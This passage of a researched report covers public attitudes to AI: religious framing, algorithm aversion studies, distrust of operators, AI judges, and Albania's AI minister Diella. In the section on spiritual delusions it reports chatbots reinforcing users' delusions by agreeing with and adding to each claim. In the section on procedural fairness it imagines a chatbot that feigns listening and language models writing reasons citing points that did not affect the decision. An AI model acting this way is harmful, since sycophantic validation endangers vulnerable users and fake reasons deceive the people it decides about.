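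Much of the religious language came from critics. One user called the expected arrival of superhuman AI the "Rapture of the Nerds", and another warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy". Some Christians online linked AI with the Antichrist. Such language connects AI with supernatural powers, but it would hardly put AI beyond question.

### Spiritual delusions

Some people reportedly become convinced that they have met God in a chatbot. Journalists and commentators often call this "AI psychosis". The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion column from January 2026, applies the term to followers of Robotheism who call themselves "spark bearers", a title their chatbots gave them, but it cites no clinical examination of any follower. The Honest Broker's *The Ten Commandments of the New AI Religion* claims that thousands of people decided ChatGPT was God, but names no source for the number. It concedes that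 its writer knows of no organised AI church with clergy and rituals.

A clinician writing a case report would examine the patient, record what she believed before she used the chatbot, and look for other causes, such as drugs or severe lack of sleep. A press story based on screenshots or a relative's account usually cannot establish whether the chatbot started the delusion, strengthened an existing one or merely gave it a subject. Long before chatbots existed, psychiatrists met patients who believed they were receiving divine messages through the radio or television.

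*Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the policy research organisation RAND, gives more systematic evidence. RAND researchers analysed 43 cases and identified ways that conversations with AI reinforced delusions. Some users believed they were in contact with the universe or a higher power. The commentary does not give the number of such users, and the 43 cases cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many chatbot users they represent.

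A chatbot could plausibly do more to strengthen a delusion than a radio could, because it can answer the user, agreeing with each new claim and adding to it. Singler points out that chatbots trained on religious and philosophical texts can speak fluently in a religious style whenever a user steers them that way. Fortune mentions that Anthropic also saw its model Claude 4 drift into mystical themes unprompted, although its engineers had not trained it to. A user who already suspects that a higher power is present could take such talk as confirmation.

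Pollak (2026), who has worked on AI-associated delusions, warns against attending only to people who develop them. He thinks a far larger group has had something like a revelation or spiritual experience with AI without losing touch with reality. Psychiatrists do not usually diagnose a belief as a delusion when it is an accepted part of someone's religion. If a church of AI became established, they might therefore have to judge the same belief differently in a member than in someone who had arrived at it alone.

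Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample whether they think a chatbot is a god or speaks for one. Shipley cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about one in ten American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That figure includes people who want to talk about a bad day at work, so it cannot show how many people hold AI sacred.

### Enchanted determinism

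AI can gain from an aura of magic even if nobody worships it. In 2020 Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford introduced the term "enchanted determinism" for the practice of describing deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, as predicting with superhuman accuracy in ways that nobody can fully explain. Weber had called the modern world "disenchanted" because people believed they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists of calculation, but experts and observers often describe it as magic.

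Campolo and Crawford argue that treating an AI system as both highly accurate and impossible to explain shields its makers from accountability. Suppose a bank uses a new model to refuse a woman a loan. When she asks why she should accept the decision, the bank tells her that the model is more accurate than any loan officer. When she asks what counted against her, the bank says that even its engineers do not know. The decision seems beyond dispute because the model is said to be so accurate, and nobody at the bank has to explain it because nobody is expected to understand the model.

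If nobody can explain the model, the bank can know it is accurate only by testing it. So even after the bank's two replies, the woman can ask who ran the tests and how often the model refused people who would have repaid.

AI's makers sometimes use the language of magic and religion. *AI and Religion* (Prohl, 2026) cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has spoken of a "magical intelligence in the sky". RAND quotes an OpenAI researcher describing developers who literally believe that building artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities, "will cause a rapture".

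In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) compares such talk with the origin myths of the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea. According to the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, the islanders justified their claims to land with stories about where their ancestors had emerged from the ground. Schmer-Galunder thinks technology founders similarly claim authority when they present themselves as visionaries. The comparison explains what founders might gain from their stories, but it doesn't show whether the public accepts their authority.

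Tully and colleagues suggest that companies emphasise how magical AI seems and aim their marketing at people who know less about it. Cutright suggests that businesses use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" to make customers more open to AI recommendations. Companies that follow this advice will encourage the kind of response that Campolo and Crawford criticise.

None of these studies tested whether magical language protects a company from blame. Bigman and colleagues' hiring experiment with sexist programmers comes closest, and suggests that drawing attention to the makers can restore blame. Admitting that nobody understands a system could also backfire, since critics can treat the admission as a reason not to use it.

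### Whether the religion is only a metaphor

Scholars and journalists may themselves be reading most of the religion into how people treat AI. Prohl, for example, says that AI has become a religion, but she is describing how people discuss and engage with it, and explicitly does not mean that they worship machines. Chereș and colleagues compare prompts to prayers and writing prompts to ritual, although few people think of rewording an everyday request, such as one for a recipe, as either. University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion?* describes an interview in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Altman that AI was "very clearly a religion", to Altman's evident surprise. It also mentions a comparison that would make ChatGPT the world's fifth largest religion, which makes sense only if every user counts as a believer.

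Shipley accepts that AI has no creed or congregation and that most users do not experience it as religious. But he argues that scholars have never agreed on criteria for religion, so they should study how people find meaning, authority and belonging through AI. This approach is a reasonable way to look for a new religion at an early stage, but it is too broad to identify one, because people also find meaning and authority in therapy, and many write to advice columns about grief.

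Most users who describe AI in religious or magical terms probably mean it as a metaphor, but some people in RAND's cases literally believed they were talking to a higher power. Such people may be very rare. Metaphors can also affect people who don't take them literally. For example, an applicant who has often heard AI described as magic may not think to ask the bank how it tested its model.

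## Doubting and refusing AI decisions

People use "distrust of AI" to describe several objections, each of which would take different evidence to answer. The woman whom the bank refused a loan might say that its score is often wrong. She might accept that the score is usually right but think it has misjudged her, because she missed payments only while she was in hospital. She might suspect that the bank designed it to get rid of poorer customers, or think that no machine should decide who gets a loan.

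| What she doubts | What she might say | What would answer her |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "The score is often wrong" | Its error rate on past applicants, compared with that of loan officers |
| Fit to her own case | "It doesn't know I was in hospital" | Its error rate for people in her situation, or a sign that someone has considered the missing fact |
| The operator's motives | "The bank built it to get rid of people like me" | What the bank told the program to aim for, who profits, and what outside auditors found |
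| A machine's right to decide | "A person should decide this" | An argument about how such decisions ought to be made, since no error rate bears on it |

### Losing confidence after seeing an error

The best-known experiments on doubt are about accuracy. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people bet on forecasts by a human or a statistical model. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each one's percentile rank among their classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model from the same kind of data.

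Some participants first watched the model forecast the results of 15 applicants, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. All but the last group saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

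The model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, so betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had watched the model work were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 in the other group. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

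The same thing happened when participants forecast airline passenger numbers, where the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. It also happened when the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it make a forecast.

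Participants who saw the model miss by an average of 22 percentiles could reasonably conclude that it was poor, but they were wrong not to hold the human to the same standard. Those who had not seen the model's forecasts trusted it more than they trusted themselves, so participants did not start out disliking algorithms.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small changes may make a forecast worse, but they probably do less harm than abandoning the algorithm, which forecasts better than the user.

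### Why studies of algorithm aversion disagree

Researchers have since used the term "algorithm aversion" for several different things. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. These include abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, giving advice less weight when it comes from a computer, and simply disliking algorithms. Filiz and colleagues use the term only when someone rejects an algorithm despite knowing that it is better.

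One person could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a shop manager who has never seen a sales forecasting program in use gives its advice more weight than a colleague's. By that test, she appreciates algorithms. She stops using the program after it makes a bad forecast, which counts as aversion. Then someone shows her that the program is right 70% of the time and her colleague 60%, and she goes back to it, so she is not averse in the strict sense.

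Dietvorst's results and the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found conflict less than they appear to, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's comparison group had not seen it fail either, and they also had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants and found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). When either condition was missing, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer research and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21).

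Effect sizes are easier to picture as the chance that a randomly chosen person who rates the AI gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rates the human. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, this is:

chance = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A result of 50% means no preference. The three figures above become 58%, 36% and 44%, so many people rate the AI higher even where aversion is strongest.

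Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was weaker in more realistic studies. Some of the older aversion may come from asking people to imagine a system they had never used. The two reviews contradict each other on robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that people prefer AI more strongly when it is a physical robot than when it is software, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots. Averages like these depend on which tasks and machines researchers tested, so neither review settles how people react to AI in general.

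### Watching a chatbot make mistakes

Dietvorst's model produced numbers, but a chatbot can argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability and then discuss five of them with an adviser. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

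When people learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to follow the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Participants generally relied heavily on the chatbot at first, and less only after seeing evidence of mistakes.

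In one experiment, Jones and colleagues also used human advisers. People followed the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record helped a chatbot more than it helped a human. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dietvorst's finding, because the helpful chatbot had a perfect record, while the statistical model in Dietvorst's study repeatedly made visible errors. Neither study shows how people would treat a chatbot that they see make a mistake one time in ten.

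Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, came closer to comparing reactions to failure. They showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human or dice. After each record, participants decided whether to count on a success next. Those in the AI and human groups later learned whether they had done well or badly, then chose an AI or a human source for one more round. Bad feedback did not turn people away from AI significantly more than from humans. But the feedback was about participants' own judgments of the records, so they may have blamed themselves.

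### The fear of being treated as average

People can accept that a system is accurate and still doubt that it will be accurate about them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment, carried out by either a doctor or a computer. They described the two as equally accurate, but 40% of students signed up when offered the doctor and only 26% when offered the computer. The researchers attributed the gap to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. Resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

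Jackson Lu, who co-wrote *AI aversion or appreciation?*, gives a similar explanation in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). He says that people want to see themselves as distinct from others and that they think AI works by rote. They welcome it for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets but resist it in therapy and job interviews.

The worry is sometimes correct. A program can use only the facts it receives, while a doctor can ask one more question. But far more people feel exceptional than are exceptional in a way that matters for the diagnosis. Suppose a program diagnoses 90% of ordinary patients correctly but only 60% of those with a rare complication, which one patient in 100 has. Doctors get 85% of both groups right. If half of 1,000 patients think they are special cases and insist on a doctor, the results change as follows:

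- 495 ordinary patients × 5% ≈ 25 more wrong diagnoses
- 5 patients with the complication × 25% ≈ 1 fewer wrong diagnosis

The refusals do more harm than good overall, but refusing is the right choice for five people. A patient cannot work out from the program's overall accuracy whether she is one of the five. She would need to know how the program performs on people with her symptoms and history.

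### Decisions people don't want machines to make

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) reported nine studies about driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. They thought a machine can neither fully think nor fully feel, which largely explained their objection. They minded less if the machine only advised a human.

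A better machine would not satisfy someone who objects for this reason. Filiz and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the difficulty of telling such an objection from a mistake. In 2020 they asked 143 German students to imagine running one of six services and to choose whether algorithms or human experts would do the work. Students knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and they received €4 if a card drawn from a pack showed a success. Choosing the humans therefore cost them, on average:

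(0.7 − 0.6) × €4 = €0.40

Even so, 39% chose the humans. The share was 49% for the three services where failure could be serious (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and 29% for dating, recipes and weather forecasts. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people reject the better option most often when the stakes are highest.

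However, a student who chose humans to assess criminal files may have believed the 70% figure and still thought that people should do this work. Acting on that principle would have cost her only forty cents. The experiment can't distinguish her from a student who gave up the money because she felt uneasy about computers, and both choices are classified as irrational.

Doubt about high-stakes AI decisions also varies a little with politics. In studies done before ChatGPT, Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that more conservative people trusted AI less with tasks such as driving and diagnosis because they saw more risk in it. They found no such gap for low-stakes tasks. In a first study of 400 people, social conservatism accounted for only 4% of the variation in people's comfort with driverless cars and 1% for medical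 diagnosis.

### Doubting whoever runs the system

People may also doubt a system because they distrust its owner. In September 2020 the UK launched an app that told people to isolate if their phone had been near that of someone with COVID-19. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research on how people responded. In a survey of 1,001 British adults, half had installed the app, and 60% of those said they regularly complied with it, or about 30% of everyone surveyed. In interviews a year after the launch, people gave low trust in the government and flaws in the app as reasons why compliance fell. Better detection of nearby phones could have fixed some of the flaws but would not have reassured someone who distrusted the government.

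When users can't see an operator's rules, they infer them from their own experience. Researchers call the resulting explanations folk theories. A common one is that a social media company is *shadowbanning* a user, or secretly hiding her posts. Suppose a woman's photos usually get about 1,000 views, and then three in a row get 300 each. She finds other users who describe the same drop and blame a particular hashtag. She removes it, her next photo gets 900 views, and she concludes that the hashtag had caused a shadowban.

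She may be right, but views go up and down anyway, and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one whatever she changes. To judge her theory, she would need to know how often such drops happen to people whom nobody is restricting. Suppose the company restricts 2% of accounts, a restricted account suffers a drop like hers 90% of the time, and an ordinary account 10% of the time:

chance of restriction = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

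A drop in views therefore makes the theory eight times as likely, but it is still probably false. Only the company knows the real percentages.

If the company would deny shadowbanning whether or not it was doing it, a denial gives her no evidence and the figure stays at 16%. The denial can even deepen her suspicion if it depends on a definition she doesn't share. In 2018 Twitter said that it did not shadowban, which it defined as making posts invisible to everyone except their author. It also said that it ranked some users' posts lower. In December 2022 journalists published internal documents that showed labels such as "Do Not Amplify" on some accounts. Twitter could say that its statement had been accurate, but many users had used the word for any hidden loss of audience, and to them the documents looked like proof that Twitter had lied.

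Kelley Cotter, who studied similar disputes on Instagram, calls it "black box gaslighting" when a platform uses its exclusive knowledge of its algorithm to make users doubt what they have correctly noticed. Folk theories are sometimes right. In 2019 the German site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had limited the reach of videos by disabled people, and the company admitted this and said it had meant to protect them from bullying. A company could settle many of these disputes by telling each user whether it has restricted her account, though this would also help spammers learn to avoid its rules.

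### The protests over A-level grades

In the summer of 2020, doubt about an algorithm brought English teenagers into the streets. The pandemic had led the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. It then used a statistical formula, which was not AI in today's sense, to award the grades. In larger classes, the formula ignored the predicted grades and worked in three steps:

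1. It took the grades that the school's students had received in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, compared with their predecessors.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose these steps give a class of 20 students two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail. The student ranked third gets a B however good she is, and the student ranked last fails even if his teacher predicted a C. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could hardly ever get the top grade.

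Past results are a poor guide to grades in very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' predictions for groups of five or fewer and gave those predictions some weight in groups of up to about 15. Teachers tended to predict generously, and private schools teach more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

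When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted, and many students lost university places. Students protested outside the Department for Education, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government withdrew the calculated grades and gave each student the higher of the teacher's prediction and the formula's result.

Unlike people refused a loan, these students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. Most also had mock exam results and a fair idea of what their teachers expected to check them against. Ofqual then confirmed their suspicions by publishing its method, and anyone could now state the objection in a sentence: the formula judged students by how other people at their school had done.

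The formula roughly achieved ministers' aim of keeping grades in line with earlier years. It was reasonably fair to the year group as a whole but could be arbitrary towards individual students, whose complaints could not be answered with figures about the whole group. Withdrawing it caused problems too. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, and students whose teachers had predicted cautiously lost out to those whose teachers had not. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although his government had set its aim.

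### What people say and what they do

Many people use AI without trusting it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of these, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

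American surveys show a similar contrast. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while one in ten were more excited than concerned. About a third had used ChatGPT by then. A June 2026 Pew report, cited by Fortune, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or companionship.

One explanation is that AI is convenient enough to use without trusting it. Suppose a chatbot's draft of a letter is good 60% of the time and saves 15 minutes when it is, and that asking for it and reading it takes five minutes:

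expected saving = (0.6 × 15) − 5 = 4 minutes

Someone who expects four in ten AI drafts to be bad still gains by asking for one. This explains why people use AI for routine tasks where they check the result, but it doesn't explain why people rely on AI output without evaluating it, as about two thirds of employees in the Melbourne survey said they had done.

In other cases, people use automated systems because they have little or no choice. Students didn't choose to have Ofqual's formula grade them, and bank customers can't apply for a loan without being scored. A worker may use a chatbot because her manager expects it. But people who ask a chatbot about a divorce have usually chosen to do so.

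Surveys and usage figures may also refer to different systems. Someone asked about "AI" may think of face recognition, driverless cars and films about killer robots, but use only a translation app from day to day. Zehnle and colleagues found that reactions depended on whether researchers called the system a robot, an assistant or an algorithm. In the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, participants have said they trust the chatbots they use more than the companies that make them. Someone with those views could truthfully report trusting AI in one survey and distrusting it in another.

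Finally, the surveys may ask a different question from the one people face when they use AI. "Is AI good for society?" is mostly about what other people will do with it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for this explanation, because it measured both how people responded to others' use of ChatGPT and how often they used it themselves, with real money at stake. Almost 3,000 people played games in pairs, and ChatGPT could make one player's decisions. In a game where a player could entrust money to a partner, 74% did so when the partner made their own decisions, but only 62% did when ChatGPT decided for the partner. Participants also cooperated less with players whose decisions ChatGPT made. But when they could hand over their own decisions to ChatGPT, they did so about 40% of the time.

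They delegated slightly more often when their partner could not find out, 41% of the time compared with 38%. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people may have expected a worse reaction if they delegated openly. Survey answers about AI may therefore partly reflect how people want others to use it. This explanation fits chatbots best, while lack of choice fits scores and automated decisions better, so neither explains the whole gap.

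### Whether doubt is a bias or sound caution

The argument that doubt is a bias rests on cases where people reject a system they have good reason to think is better. Dietvorst's participants lost money by doing this, and the allocators at Tapestry who overruled a simple forecast lost their company sales. In medicine, the same habit could lead to deaths. People may also compare AI with humans unfairly, because they overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers.

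Defenders of doubt can reply that laboratory experiments give people information they usually lack in ordinary life. In Filiz and colleagues' experiment, the students knew the exact success rates. A patient or loan applicant seldom does, and the figures she sees often come from the seller. Refusing a system of unknown accuracy may be sensible even if the system later proves accurate.

Algorithms also repeat the same mistakes, while people's mistakes vary. Suppose a program misreads 5% of scans and each doctor misreads 10%. If the doctors' errors are unrelated, two doctors will both misread a scan about 1% of the time (10% × 10%). A second hospital running the same program on the same scan will repeat the first one's error, so the chance that both answers are wrong stays at 5%. A patient who can get a second opinion therefore has some reason to prefer doctors, even though the program is more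 accurate than any one of them. Real doctors share some blind spots, which weakens this argument but doesn't eliminate it.

Doubt about an AI's decisions can sensibly be called a bias only when it concerns their accuracy. Someone who thinks a judge should be human is not misjudging the AI's accuracy, though her view may mean accepting more wrong verdicts. People can also be wrong to doubt the motives behind an AI, but correcting them takes information about its operator.

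Even where accuracy is the issue, people's main problem seems to be that they react to the mistakes they see, not that they doubt AI too much or too little. Dietvorst's participants abandoned a good model because they saw its errors, while Jones's participants kept following a bad chatbot because they missed its errors. Telling people to trust AI more would have helped the first group and harmed the second. Both groups could have used a record of how often the system and the alternative were right.

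## When people accept AI decisions as legitimate

Whether people accept a decision as legitimate depends partly on how the decision-maker reached it. A man who loses a court case is more likely to accept the result if he thinks the judge listened to him and applied the law evenly.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) describes *procedural justice* as the perceived fairness of the process that leads to an outcome. Tom Tyler and other psychologists usually break it into four criteria: a chance to be heard, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives.

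### Which criteria an opaque system can meet

A credit-scoring program gives people little chance to be heard because it takes in only the facts its form asks for. A woman who missed payments while in hospital has nowhere to say so. A chatbot could let her tell the whole story and ask her for dates, but she would not know whether her answers had affected the decision. A human official can ignore her too, but he may have to write down his reasons, and his superior can question him about them.

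Neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone and favouring no one. AI has an initial advantage because the machine heuristic leads people to expect neutrality from it. A program does run the same calculation for every applicant, but when that calculation is hidden, applicants cannot compare how they were treated. People who call the program neutral are therefore mostly assuming that it is.

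Respect means being polite to people and treating them as holders of rights. Chatbots are nearly always polite, and showing feeling may be enough to get people to accept their decisions. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot judge showed empathy for a defendant. Participants trusted it as much as a human judge and accepted its sentence just as readily. The robot presumably felt nothing, so the participants were responding to how it behaved.

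A decision-maker has trustworthy motives if it wants to do right by the people it decides about. A program has no motives, so people have to consider those of whoever runs it. Two benefits offices might use the same program, one to find everyone who qualifies and the other to cut spending, and their refusal letters could be identical.

### Two correct refusals

Suppose two women, Ana and Bea, apply for a disability benefit in neighbouring towns. In Ana's town, a program decides from her form and sends her a letter. In Bea's town, she first describes her condition to an official for twenty minutes, and the program takes what she said into account. Each town gets 95% of its decisions right, and both women are correctly refused. Does Bea have more reason to accept the decision?

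Someone who values hearings only because they lead to correct decisions should say no, since the two procedures are equally accurate. But equally accurate procedures can make mistakes about different people, and neither town's pattern of mistakes is obviously fairer. Ana's town probably makes most of its mistakes about people whose circumstances don't fit the form, and those people can do nothing to prevent the mistakes. Bea's town lets them explain themselves, but it may make more mistakes about people who are shy or speak the language badly.

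A hearing may also matter apart from its effect on the decision, as a way of recognising that a person has something to say about her own life. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a target that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still found it fairer than those who never spoke did.

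This makes it easy to win acceptance dishonestly. Suppose a third town has a chatbot that listens to each claimant for twenty minutes, thanks her and deletes the conversation. Its claimants might accept their refusals more readily than Ana does, although the town has deceived them. A human official who invites comments he means to ignore is no better, but his written reasons may show that he ignored them. A language model can write reasons that mention every point a claimant raised, even if none of them affected the result. An auditor could test this by running the same case with and without the hospital stay to see whether the decision changes, but the claimant can't.

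### Experiments on AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. The cases were a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a criminal sentence. The researchers also varied whether the parties had a hearing and whether people could interpret the decision.

Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer than the AI ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and Chen and colleagues think such measures could perhaps close it. Even then, an AI judge would not seem as fair as a human judge who also offered a hearing and interpretable decisions.

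Participants preferred the human mainly because they expected a more accurate result and more thorough consideration, and less because they thought an AI would not let the parties speak or understand their point of view. Some people who seem to object to a machine's right to judge may therefore doubt its competence instead.

In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) asked 1,822 people across two experiments to imagine taking a case to court. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. An analysis of their pooled data, with 3,039 participants, supported this. Trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated. For example, Watamura and colleagues report that people trusted it less in a divorce case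 when the partner had mental health problems.

Watamura and colleagues gave each participant conflicting recommendations from a human judge and an AI, whereas the studies above had each participant consider only one of the two. They based the task on Japan's lay judge system, in which citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together. In December 2023, 1,735 Japanese adults read about a woman who had strangled her sleeping husband. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other she was fed up with his chronic illness. Participants then learned that an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. They chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

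People did not side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, though the researchers had expected them to because such circumstances call for human understanding. The history of abuse lowered the average rating from 5.20 to 3.43, but it made no significant difference which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI. A second experiment, in which 1,731 other people read about a man who had killed his mother, gave the same result. The average rating was 5.98 when he had resented her pressing him to leave the house, and 3.64 when she had terminal cancer and wanted to die.

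Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI. Their design cannot show this. Suppose that each participant's answer has three parts:

answer = facts of the case + a × judge's recommendation + b × AI's recommendation

A recommendation of prison counts as +1 and a suspended sentence as −1, while a and b are the weights that people give to the judge and the AI. Because the two always disagreed, the groups' average answers differ by:

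(facts + a − b) − (facts − a + b) = 2(a − b)

A difference of zero means that a equals b. Both could be large, or both could be zero, in which case participants ignored both advisers and decided from the facts. A group that saw no recommendations would have shown which was the case.

Each experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly 0.4 points on the eight-point scale, so a strong preference for human judges would probably have shown up. However, the main analysis excluded about half of the participants in each experiment because they failed at least one of three questions about the story. Those who remained read more carefully than average, and careful readers may rely less on advice.

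Nobody in these experiments stood to lose money, a marriage or their liberty. The short descriptions also left "AI judge" mostly undefined, so one reader may have imagined a polite chatbot and another a scoring formula. These studies are therefore better evidence of what people expect from AI judges than of how a litigant would react to losing in front of one. By contrast, the teenagers who protested against Ofqual's formula in 2020 were reacting to grades they had actually received.

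### AI as a policy-maker

Policy-makers, unlike judges, decide what the rules should be and whose interests count most. Starke and Lünich's 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, reports an experiment in which 572 people each received a description of one of three ways of making EU policy: by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by both together. The experiment measured views on three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens can take part (input legitimacy), whether the process is sound (throughput legitimacy), and whether the resulting policies are good (output legitimacy).

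Participants tended to see the AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated politicians working with an AI as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but saw politicians alone as the most open to citizens' participation. That view of openness is reasonable, because voters can lobby a politician or vote her out.

Acceptance of the mixed arrangement is harder to interpret because "together" covers very different practices. A minister who reads an AI's forecast and then argues with her colleagues is deciding with an AI, and so is one who signs whatever it produces. The study also predates ChatGPT, and participants compared institutions they knew with a system that did not exist.

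### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had begun that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Dawn (2025) reported that Diella would take "all decisions on public tenders", in which firms bid for state contracts, and that Rama promised to make these tenders completely free of corruption. According to Firstpost, the ministries would gradually hand over their power to award contracts.

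Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama presented Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends and does not accept coffees, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins". Such immunity would be an advantage in a small country where officials often know the bidders. But people still choose the criteria for each tender and decide which tenders go through the system, and they can alter the program.

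DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a member. It made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The government published nothing about the system's training data, code or human supervisors, and an information technology specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that earlier political avatars had proposed policies or monitored what voters wanted. Diella, by contrast, seemed likely to have a say in who received public money.

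When Rama played a video speech by Diella in parliament on 18 September, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Fortune (2025) notes that the opposition did not explain how the government would use Diella to hide corruption. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had distracted his opponents into debating an avatar instead of his programme.

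Some members of the public were sceptical for a different reason. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* quotes social media users who wrote that even Diella would be corrupted in Albania and that the stealing would continue. They doubted the people around the machine, so figures on its accuracy would not address their concern. These comments can't show what most Albanians thought, and there seems to be no representative survey of their views.

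Some of the attention went to Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses. Like the clerk who announces a bank's refusal, she was the person people could see, although she had no control over the system. She told Reuters, according to Ta Nea, that strangers call her Diella and think she is a minister, and that she is harassed online. She says she agreed to be the face of an assistant on the services portal but not of a minister, and is suing for €1 million. The government denies misusing her likeness. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella at once but allowed the case to continue.

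A year after the announcement, the agency that built Diella was under suspicion. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Tirana Times (2026) adds that on 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure. The investigation was continuing that month, nobody had yet been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts. The allegations do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they do show why a bidder might want to know about its operators as well as the machine.

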